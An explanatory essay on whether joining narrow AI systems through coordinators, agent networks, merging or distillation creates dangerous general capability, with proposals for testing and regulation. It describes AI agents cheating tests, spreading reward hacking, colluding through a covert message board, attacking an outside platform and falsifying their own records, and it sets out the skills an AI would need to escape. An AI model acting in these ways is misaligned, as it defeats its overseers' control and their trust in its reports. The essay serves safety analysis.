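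The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 show that AI can cause harm without AGI. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. However, the models that attackers can download or rent are mostly general, so these attacks are weak evidence about what a narrow hacking program could do.

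### The argument that narrowness protects

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, explain why an AI agent might need many skills to escape. An agent could acquire the goal of preserving itself by accident, because staying in operation helps with almost any other goal. To prevent anyone from shutting it down, it might have to plan far ahead, hide its intentions, persuade or pay people, break into computers and copy itself to machines its developers don't control. Chess engines and protein predictors lack the general knowledge for this. Bengio and colleagues think developers can be confident that a narrow system won't escape by itself if they choose a domain for it that excludes skills such as persuasion and hacking, even if the system is superhuman within that domain.

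Joining systems could remove this protection. Suppose escape has four stages, each needing a different skill: planning, persuasion, hacking and self-maintenance (keeping copies running without the developer's help). Each of four specialist systems has a 90% chance of succeeding at the stage that needs its own skill and a 5% chance at each of the others. A specialist acting alone would escape with a probability of 0.9 × 0.05³, or about 1 in 9,000. If each specialist handled its own stage and working together caused no extra failures, the probability would be 0.9⁴, or 66%.

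These numbers are invented, and the huge difference between them depends on two assumptions. One is that escape requires all four skills. But persuasion and hacking may be alternatives, since a system that can talk an employee into copying its weights does not have to break in. Human helpers could also handle self-maintenance. Bengio and colleagues point out that some people would be happy to see AI replace humanity, and such people might run the servers.

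The other assumption is that a system can't get a missing skill from outside. Bengio and colleagues describe how an escaped AI could pay people or companies to do tasks, perhaps with money stolen from cryptocurrency wallets. If each specialist in the example had a 50% chance of successfully buying each missing skill, its probability of escaping would be 0.9 × 0.5³, or 11%, which is a thousand times as high as before even though the systems haven't been combined.

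Planning is much harder to buy than the other three skills. A system that plans well might recognise that it needs a hacker, find one and check the work. A hacking program that can't plan would not identify what else it needed. Ngo raised a similar objection to coordinators, that splitting up an unfamiliar job takes a broad understanding of the world. Narrowness therefore reduces the danger most when a system lacks that understanding, and less when it lacks only one particular skill. Adding a general coordinator to a set of specialists could also increase the danger more than adding another specialist would.

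Bengio and colleagues mention two more ways the protection could fail. Narrow agents with complementary skills might collude (see "Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole"), and a narrow system might find a way to create more capable versions of itself. A system specialized in AI research would be an obvious candidate for creating such versions, so AI research is a poor domain for anyone relying on narrowness.

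Drexler expected developers to keep systems narrow because spare abilities use up resources. He thought an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's route, just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. Language models can now do both tasks. Bengio and colleagues note that transferring knowledge between subjects also helps systems reason by analogy. Narrow systems may still be safer, but developers often have to give up some ability to keep them narrow.

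### Access and skill

A system also needs some way to act on the world. Bengio and colleagues call the actions available to a system its affordances, and compare a system with none to a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't move. Even a system confined to one computer has some affordances, because it can try to influence the people who read its answers. Internet access adds far more, enough for some people to run organisations remotely.

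For accidents, access can matter more than skill. The trading programs in the 2010 flash crash could not persuade anyone or plan an escape, but they could place orders in a real market. Escape depends more on skill, because a skilled enough system may be able to get access that nobody gave it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, so an agent may break out of its limits without aiming to preserve itself.

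Weight merging and distillation pool systems' skills but not their access, because passwords and permissions belong to the software around a model. A coordinator can pool both. If one of its specialists can read a company's email and another can pay the company's bills, the coordinator can send money in response to an email. But a merged or distilled model holds all its skills in one set of weights, which a thief, or the model itself, might copy in a single step. Someone who wanted to take the abilities of a patchwork of agents elsewhere would have to copy or replace many agents that run on different firms' computers.

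### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The word "general" often stands for more than breadth. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, separates three properties: autonomy, or independence of action; generality, or breadth and adaptability; and intelligence, or competence at cognitive tasks. For him, full AGI has all three at or above the level of the most capable people, and he considers this "triple-intersection" far more dangerous than any one or two of them. Some familiar systems, with rough ratings, show how the properties can come apart:

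| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Low | Low | High |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | Medium |
| Chatbot that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| Agent that runs a long software project | High | High | High |

Aguirre wrote that the systems existing at the time lacked at least one of the three. The agents of late 2026 come much closer to having all three, though none of the models Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

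Aguirre recommends building what he calls Tool AI, which avoids the triple-intersection, and he thinks people can combine such tools into sophisticated systems while keeping oversight. But as the table shows, a chatbot has generality and AlphaFold has great skill in its own field. A simple program can add autonomy by running the chatbot repeatedly. Together they could have all three properties even though no part does. Aguirre's recommendation can still work, but only if people keep control of the whole system as well as each tool.

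Bengio and colleagues instead think that dangerous agency needs affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. They don't list generality as a separate condition but treat narrowness as one way of limiting intelligence, so in their scheme a very general system could be safe if it had no goals.

Autonomy depends largely on the software around a model. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how much of a program's course the model controls:

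1. The model produces an output that has no effect on what the program does next.
2. It chooses between paths that people wrote.
3. It chooses a tool and what to put into it.
4. It decides which steps to take and when to stop.
5. It writes new code and runs it.

The same general model can work at any of these levels. OpenAI's router for GPT-5 was at the second level, although the models it chose between were general. Drawing on a review of products and earlier research, Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as people give up control. At the first level, a person can catch a false statement before acting on it, while at the fourth, the system may base ten further steps on it before anyone looks. They did not measure how often each level causes harm. They oppose building systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. Agents that write and run code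 are now common, so the risk depends heavily on how well those limits restrict them.

### Why tools become agents

If autonomy is a large part of the danger, developers could build general systems that only answer questions. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this arrangement would not last, partly because waiting for a person slows the system down. If a person takes up half the time needed for a trading decision, then by Amdahl's law even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the overall speed. Trading firms can remove that limit by removing the person, and each has a reason to do so before its competitors.

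Human involvement may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", players use engines to help them choose moves. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the engine to check for blunders. By around 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes that the other side's engine could exploit increasingly decided games.

Branwen's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which examples to learn from, which experiment to run and how long to work on a problem. It can also act as a tool by taking no other action, so in principle it should never do worse than one. This assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. The argument also understates how much a system can learn without acting, because pre-training on a fixed collection of text supplies much of the breadth of today's models. The economic argument has held up better, since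 companies now sell agents for many kinds of work that chatbots only advised on a few years ago.

Even a system that is only a tool can advise its owner to make it an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal using its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most capable, so the best plan may be to put it in charge.

Turning a tool into an agent can also be very easy. Bengio and colleagues propose a Scientist AI that explains the world and estimates probabilities but has no goals. They acknowledge that a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next, carry out the answer and report what happened. A short program could do the same. Autonomy is therefore probably the easiest of Aguirre's three properties to add to a system that already has the other two, and adding it does not require a second AI system.

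### Would a combined system have goals of its own?

Drexler thought it was a mistake to assume that a set of very intelligent services would act as one agent. A standard theorem of decision theory shows that any system with consistent preferences acts as if maximising some numerical score, called utility, but such a system need not want anything from the wider world. For example, a system that acts only once or is indifferent to every outcome can't be inconsistent, so it satisfies the theorem without having any such wants.

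He added that a system made of rational agents need not act rationally as a whole. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents, and agents that each act rationally can reach a result that all of them like less than some alternative. A customer can talk to one service or to its competitor, which would make no sense if the two services were a single agent. A service that is a fixed function, such as a translator that always gives the same output for the same input, can't negotiate with the others.

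Drexler accepted that people could combine services into an agent on purpose, and that agents might also emerge unintentionally, as animals with minds evolved from simpler ancestors.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as a collective agent if we can predict its joint actions by treating them as the rational pursuit of a goal. To exclude Drexler's indifferent agents, the paper calls an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes with its circumstances.

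The main example is a common reinforcement learning design with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Suppose action A brings a reward of 3 and action B brings 5, but the critic starts by predicting 6 for A and 4 for B. The actor picks A and gets 3, so the critic lowers its prediction for A to 3. The actor then picks B and gets 5, so the critic raises its prediction for B to 5. If the reward for B later falls to 1, the critic lowers that prediction and the actor goes back to A. The actor responds only to predictions and the critic only to its own errors, but together they behave like one agent that pursues reward.

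Actor-critic systems answer Drexler's point about separate communication, because the actor and critic together still pursue reward even though an engineer can inspect the critic without the actor. They are weaker evidence that goals emerge by accident, since engineers designed them to pursue reward.

Human organisations provide cases that nobody designed in this way. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, describes three workers who own a company and have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety measure. Each thinks the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable:

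| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The workers unanimously reject the sacrifice if they vote on the conclusion, but accept it if they vote on each reason and derive the conclusion from the results. In the second case, the company acts on a judgement that none of them holds. Pettit and his fellow philosopher Christian List have shown that this conflict is hard to avoid, because a group can't be sure of both following its members' views on every issue and keeping its own views consistent. The same problem arises over time, when earlier decisions imply an answer that most members now reject. Pettit argues that groups with a purpose tend to choose consistency, and that this gives them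 minds of their own.

Critics reply that members can anticipate the result and answer strategically. If worker A falsely denies that the danger is serious, only C still affirms it, and the company rejects the sacrifice. We would then explain the outcome by the workers' strategies rather than by a group mind. AI components may be less likely to behave this way. A fixed function answers the question it receives regardless of how a coordinator will use the answer. That makes it unlikely to join a conspiracy, as Drexler said, but it also won't intervene when the procedure leads to a conclusion that every component would have rejected.

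A group can coordinate without being an agent. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List says an agent must represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and be able to act on both. He thinks firms and states qualify because we can't explain what they do without treating them as agents. Pedestrians on a street don't qualify, and neither do workers on strike, since their individual aims explain the strike. Genewein and colleagues expect that groups of AGI agents, such as fully automated companies, could qualify and have aims distinct from their members'. They think such groups might form through markets as well as by design.

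The agents' message board from July 2026 is a difficult case. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) argues that explaining what an agent did requires knowing its original task and also what other agents had promised, which jobs they had passed on through the board and what conventions they had settled on. An agent called PHASEONE[big] did much of the coordinating, but it was not the only source of the collective project. The paper does not claim that the board met all the conditions for group agency. The agents also had similar tasks, so many of them might have tried to find out how the test was scored even without a shared plan.

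Behaviour may not settle such cases. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, and asks whether seventeen instances of Claude are one agent or seventeen. Two instances can act alike while pursuing different goals, or act differently while pursuing the same one. A test based on prediction, like Jørgensen and colleagues', could therefore treat a group whose members have different goals as one agent until circumstances changed and they began to act differently.

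Memory is a more practical indicator. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent needs a lasting record of its goal to keep pursuing it. A router that handles each request separately has nowhere to store such a record, but a coordinator with a standing plan and shared memory can store one and hold later agents to earlier agents' decisions. In an open network, the record might be spread over many companies' computers, so that no single owner could read or erase the whole record.

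## Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

A group of AI systems can be dangerous even if the group has no goals of its own. Developers often test each system alone, but joining it to others can change its weights, the information it receives or what its output is used for. A system can therefore pass all its own tests and still make a combined system less safe.

### Splitting a harmful job

Suppose a school forbids students to let AI write their essays, and every chatbot follows the rule. A student asks one chatbot for an outline, another for a few sentences on each point and a third for help with style. The student then hands in an essay written by AI, even though no single chatbot wrote the whole essay.

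People can split much more harmful jobs in the same way. A model refuses a request when it recognises the harm in it, so if each piece of a job looks harmless, every model can follow its rules and still help. If some pieces do look harmful, a capable model with good safety training can do the difficult pieces that look harmless, while a weaker model without such training does the easy pieces that the first would refuse.

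Testing the models one at a time can't reveal this problem, because the harm only appears when someone puts the pieces together. A coordinator receives the whole job, but it may have had little training in when to refuse. The rewards that Su and colleagues used to train their coordinator, for example, did not teach it to refuse. If a person splits up the job instead, no AI system receives all of it.

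Splitting a task still takes knowledge, as Ngo argued about coordinators. That limits what a novice can do, unless a general model without safeguards does the planning.

### What merging does to safety training

Safety training changes a model's weights, so merging those weights with another model's can weaken its effects. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging two chat models with their base models in varying proportions. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, so the merged models lost some of their safety training but little of their knowledge of dangerous subjects.

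Merging aligned models with a misaligned one, which behaves in ways its developers would not want, can compromise safety. Hammoud and colleagues showed this in a 2024 paper subtitled "One bad model spoils the bunch", as Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) recount in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*.

Newer experiments suggest that the outcome depends on what the other models contain. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, used models trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Such models also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Merging a medical model in equal parts with a harmless one left only about 1% of this broader misbehaviour, while merging it with the financial model left more than 90%. Averaging preserves what two task vectors have in common, whether a useful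 skill or a flaw. Developers can't expect merging to dilute a problem that all their specialists learned from the same bad data.

Dilution can also hide a danger. In one test, the harmless model made up 40% of the mix. The merged model had lost 90% of its harmful answers to unrelated questions but only 63% of its harmful medical answers. Someone who checked it with general questions might conclude that it was safe and then let it advise patients. (Zhou and Rodolà merged adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a fixed base, so merges of whole models may behave differently.)

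The same study offers some reassurance about new abilities: at least in this case, merging could not reproduce an ability that depended on learning two tasks together. A model trained on both tasks extracted a secret word from another model's internal activity 23.7% of the time, though nobody had trained it to do so. Models trained on only one of the tasks never got above 9.5%, and no merge of them got above 12.6%.

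Safety training can also conflict with other safety training. Choudhary and colleagues made two specialists from a small model with a billion weights. One graded how harmful a medical request was on a four-level scale, and the other refused requests that used tricks to get around a model's rules. Both did their own job well, but merging kept only the refusals:

| Model | Harm graded correctly (%) | Trick requests refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
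|---|---|---|---|
| Grading specialist | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Merged by TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| Merged by TIES with DARE | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

Scores near 1% are far worse than guessing, so these merged models had probably stopped giving grades. The two task vectors barely overlapped, but the refusal specialist's changes were four to five times as large and dominated the merge. That specialist had also trained on about 29 times as many examples. When Choudhary and colleagues gave both specialists equal amounts of data, most merged models still lost the grading skill. The exception, merged using TIES with DARE, graded 20.0% of requests correctly but refused only 29.2% of the trick requests. This evidence comes from one small model and one pair of skills, but it shows that a merged model can pass a test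 of refusals after losing the finer judgement that one of its parts had.

Merging can also make models safer. Fine-tuning a model for a speciality often erodes its safety training. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging the weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces this loss while improving performance on the new task. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) reports that merging safety training into specialist models for medicine and finance made them substantially safer with little or no loss of skill. But Song and Zheng warn that subtracting the same kind of task vector, instead of adding it, can remove a model's safety training.

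There is less evidence on honesty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) covers a related quality, whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer. Merged models generally did better than the separate models they combined, which were trained for different measures of this quality. But merges that included a model trained on one measure, which involves paraphrasing, sometimes scored below the base model. A model can explain faithfully how it reached a false answer, so these results are weak evidence about whether training against lying would still work after a merge.

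### Traits that pass from teacher to student

Distillation can give a student traits that nobody meant to teach it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
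2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it now says "cat" more often than before.

More worrying traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Student models became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or written reasoning, even though researchers had filtered the data.

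In the original experiments, this worked when teacher and student shared a base model, and a toy network shows why. Suppose it has two weights, *a* and *b*, that both start at 0. It outputs the number *a* + *b*, and its fondness for cats is *b*. Training the teacher to love cats raises *b* to 2, so the teacher now outputs 2 instead of 0. The student starts from the same base and is trained to output 2. Both weights affect the output equally, so training raises each to 1, and the student ends up with half the teacher's fondness for cats. In a network with a different base, fondness for cats might depend on a third weight that has no effect on the output, so the same training would leave that fondness unchanged.

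The theory is similar for real networks, which have billions of weights. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) explains that a student model will acquire its teacher's traits if it starts with weights close enough to the teacher's, because learning to match the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights toward those traits.

Specialist teachers usually meet this condition because developers tend to make them from the student model or a closely related one. A programming teacher might pass every programming test and still have learned to behave badly in some other kind of conversation, and nobody would look for signs of that in its answers about code.

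A student model can also pick up a teacher's preference without a shared base, but the effect is much weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students on lists of numbers. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students had a stronger preference for the teacher's favourite animal than any student in a control group, and the median gain was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19% of the students had a stronger preference than every control student, and the median gain was less than one point.

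The advantage of a shared base became inconsistent when the teacher rated text that the student had written, a setup closer to how developers combine specialists. In this setup, a fondness for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Tang and colleagues also found that teachers trained to love bears on first-person documents had a stronger preference than those trained on third-person ones, but passed on less of it. Testing a teacher's own preference may therefore not reveal how much of it the student will inherit.

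Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended heavily on context. One student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it was given the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when they trained all the weights, though their model had only 160 million.

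The experiment most relevant to developers tested whether teacher models pass harmful behaviour to their students. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) deliberately made teacher models misaligned, then used them to rate the answers of students made from the same base model. As in NVIDIA's method, the teachers were given only the tokens the student had written. With Llama models of 8 billion weights, the original model gave harmful answers to 6.7% of test questions, the teachers to 83.3%, and the students, after distillation on harmless prompts, to 67.2%. In a similar experiment, filtering out the student's own misaligned answers during training did not prevent the transfer.

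The prompts the student practised on made a large difference. When they were mathematics problems, the student's rate of harmful answers reached only 24.5%. A flawed specialist that rates only mathematics may therefore do less damage than one that rates ordinary conversation. Askin and colleagues also found that aligned teachers could bring misaligned students back close to the original model's behaviour. They used one teacher at a time, so it is unclear what happens when one bad teacher works alongside ten good ones.

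### Cheating spreads through a shared record

Agents that stay separate can influence one another without any change to their weights. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, writing down the design and predictions for each beforehand. Every agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Vaid instructed the agents not to use tricks to pass the test and to report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer.

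When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, and 94% of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted then cheated too. These rates and the results below all come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4 |
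| A cheat marked as accepted | 94 |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68 |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34 |
| A cheat with no mark | 76 |
| A cheat with no mark, and one warning from an honest agent | 15 |
| A cheat with no mark, and two warnings | 3 |

The cheat showed agents a method that worked, and they apparently took the "accepted" mark as permission to use it. Permission could be enough even without an example. When Vaid told single agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen it done.

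Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But the result depended heavily on the task. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The effect also varied by model. After seeing one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated in 86% of cases, almost ten times as often as before, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rate more than tripled, to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A model can therefore resist this influence, but testing it alone would not show whether it does. Claude models may not always be the most resistant, since Vaid cites another team that found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

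Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results therefore show how readily cheating spreads in that setting once it has started, but not how often it would start in ordinary work.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened outside a controlled experiment. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store and used the store to set up a message board on 8 July. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and by 13 July the board held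 over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they got the answers, so they organised large projects to fool it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the rest. METR concluded that together the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects on 11 July, and more than half of the agents on the board joined it. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out, but the others continued.

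The agents also learned to falsify parts of the records of their actions, and METR found such falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that every falsification the investigators saw was a small test that was easy to notice, and that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read the material.

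None of these agents was narrow. Most of the activity came from one unreleased general model, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The break-in is therefore poor evidence that joining narrow systems creates a dangerous general one, but much better evidence that a group of agents can do things its developer would not expect from testing each one separately, and that supposedly isolated agents may not actually be isolated.

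### Collusion between specialists

Agents collude when they work together against the interests of the people they are supposed to serve. Bengio and colleagues argue that AI systems could do this without being programmed to. If two systems can reach their goals more easily by cooperating against people's interests, cooperation is the rational choice for both. Complementary skills strengthen the incentive, because a planner gains more from working with a hacker than with another planner. They are especially concerned about copies of one system, which may share the same goals. They also think advanced AI systems might cooperate more easily than people do, since they can communicate faster and might be able to inspect one another's workings.

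Drexler responded to this kind of worry in a 2019 report, arguing that developers can readily prevent collusion among highly capable question-answering systems by making deceptive cooperation difficult. He proposed using systems with different abilities, knowledge and roles. Some would compete to propose solutions and others to find flaws in them, and the critics would have no memory of earlier rounds. A critic that let a bad proposal through couldn't then expect a favour in return, and a rival critic would gain by exposing it. In 2023 he added that developers can make language models differ through training and instructions, and that communication between models and lasting memory are optional.

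The Hugging Face agents met almost none of these conditions. Most were copies of one model, many had the same reason to fool the scoring program, and the message board gave them a shared memory. They could also act, while Drexler was writing about systems that answer questions. So the break-in does not refute his argument, but it casts doubt on the word "readily", because the agents created a way to communicate even though OpenAI had chosen to have no communication between them.

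Vaid's experiments give Drexler some support. Claude's behaviour shows that a group of different models can include some that don't go along with the rest. Memory also affected how often agents cheated. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. But the cheating spread through the shared record in the first place, and a team can hardly build on its members' work without one.

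Commercial pressure also works against Drexler's conditions. Shared memory and easy communication make a team of agents more useful, and copies of one model are cheaper to build than a variety of models. Specialists with different jobs may also be less varied than they look, since many come from one base model and could share its flaws. Drexler's design seems sound for a developer who controls every component and will give up some performance for safety. But nobody can impose it on an open network, where each owner chooses what its agents remember and whom they talk to.

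### When parts check one another

A combined system can also be safer than its parts, because one component can catch another's mistakes. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, although it used the same model as the agents that cheated. The model could evidently recognise the cheat when used to review the code.

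The timing and wording of a warning matter, though. After a cheat had been marked as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no mark. An honest agent's note in the record about why it had stopped work made almost no difference, while a warning in the team's chat that named the faulty test and the rule had a large effect. Rejecting a cheat also doesn't stop it from spreading if other agents can still read it. In Vaid's experiment, a third of the agents that could read a rejected cheat went on to cheat themselves.

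Several reviewers are better than one only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of harmful actions get past all three. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, about 5% get past them. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot would hardly help. Models built from the same base model, or distilled from the same teachers, are more likely to share blind spots, so adding one reviewer from another model family may catch more harmful actions than adding several copies of the first.

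## Testing, containing and regulating a combined system

An overseer can test a single model before release, withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous, and hold its developer responsible for harm. All three jobs change when an ability comes from a combination, and they change differently for each way of combining:

| Combined system | What to test | What to switch off | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
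| Coordinator with specialists | The coordinator with every specialist, tool and permission it will have in use | The coordinator and all the jobs it has handed out | Mainly the company that runs it |
| Open network of agents | Groups of agents, repeatedly, because members come and go | Single agents, the links between them or the whole network | The agents' owners, in shares that are hard to settle |
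| Merged model | The merged model, including safety tests that its parts have passed | Every copy of the weights | Mainly the developer that merged it |
| Distilled model | The student, including its behaviour outside the teachers' subjects | Every copy of the weights | Mainly the student's developer |

The last column shows who was best placed to prevent the harm, and a court might divide the blame differently.

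Nobody can test every group of agents in a network. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and a new version of one agent makes the results for 49 pairs out of date. Testers have to pick the groups that matter most, such as an agent that can read private files together with one that can send messages outside the company.

Stopping a network is also harder than stopping one program. Suppose an agent hands parts of a job to three others, each of those hands parts to three more, and each of those does the same. If an overseer stops only the first agent, the other 39 keep working.

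### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues assume that any single safeguard will sometimes fail, so they propose four layers of safeguards: rules for the market where agents trade, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation from outside. The layers back each other up well only if they tend to fail for different reasons.

Most of the detail is in the market's rules. Agents would trade in an environment insulated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. They would get outside data only through approved gateways, and a person would check payments, messages and code before they took effect in the real world. Tomašev and colleagues favour a few monitored openings over complete insulation, which would be safer, because the market is valuable for its ability to affect the world.

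Barriers would also divide the market into sub-markets. An agent in the sub-market for running code could not directly call one in the sub-market for data access, and its request would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway. A coordinator could still read a company's email and pay its bills, but any payment prompted by an email would have to go through a gateway too.

Circuit breakers would slow or stop the agents when something unusual happened, much as stock exchanges pause trading when prices fall too fast. The trigger might be a jump in the number of transactions, one group taking over much of the computing power, or agents creating new tools at an unusual rate. A mild response would be to raise fees or limit how often certain agents can act. The strongest would be to pause all non-essential activity until somebody had explained the anomaly. Tomašev and colleagues want the triggers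 to be secret and to change over time, because agents that know the limit is 1,000 transactions a minute can stay at 990.

To trace responsibility, the market would give every agent, including those created by other agents, an identity that nobody can forge and link it to a verified legal owner. A shared log would record what each agent did and decided. Each entry would include a short code computed from the previous entry, so changing an old entry would create a mismatch with the code stored in the next one. This exposes later tampering, but it doesn't detect entries that were false when they were written. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in falsified some of their records, so the market's software should write the log instead of the agents.

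Agents would also deposit a bond before taking on a high-stakes job, and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose cheating would earn an agent's owner $1,000, and the overseer catches 20% of cheats and takes back the gain as well as the bond. On average, the owner would gain 0.8 × $1,000 = $800 and lose 0.2 times the bond, so cheating is profitable if the bond is less than $4,000. Bonds may deter fraud, but no bond could cover the damage from a pandemic.

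The second layer, baseline safety, sets conditions for entering the market. Each agent would have to resist manipulation by other agents, run inside its own restricted environment and have a reliable way for authorised people to stop it. Stopping the 39 agents in the example above would require keeping track of every subtask that an agent has passed on. The agents would also need to restart safely after a false alarm, since a job stopped halfway may leave something paid for but not ordered.

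Safety checks take time and money, so agents that skip them have a competitive advantage. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let careful agents charge more. This could work if customers bear the cost of accidents, but customers have little reason to pay extra when their agents harm strangers.

Monitoring software would search the record of transactions for signs that the network had become general and for patterns that may indicate collusion, such as circular payments. Independent human overseers would have the authority to step in. Testers would attack groups of agents as well as single ones, and after an incident, investigators would have tools for working out which action led to which result.

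The fourth layer is regulation, including liability, insurance and limits on how much power any group of agents can gather. Tomašev and colleagues point out that company law already deals with harm that no single person caused, because it holds the firm liable instead of each employee. They suggest creating something similar for groups of agents. But unlike a firm, a group of agents that forms for one job and then dissolves has no assets, directors or address unless the law requires them. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer could charge more for risky agents and refuse to cover the worst.

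Even with a complete log, blame can be hard to assign. If one agent leaves a warning out of a summary, another acts on the summary and a third fails to check the result, the log records what each did but not how much each contributed to the harm.

### Are visible exchanges easier to govern than hidden reasoning?

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents may be "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI. An overseer of a network can read the agents' messages, slow them down and decide which agents may talk to each other, while a single model's reasoning happens inside it. The Hugging Face break-in gives this some support, because METR reconstructed much of what happened from the agents' message board. A single model that had planned the same attack internally would probably have left less to read.

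But a network of agents still has hidden reasoning, because each agent contains its own model and shares only what it puts in its messages. Agents may also coordinate without sending messages. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high just by watching the market. The claim is therefore strongest for a network of simple, narrow parts, where the messages contain most of the reasoning, and weakest for a group of powerful general models.

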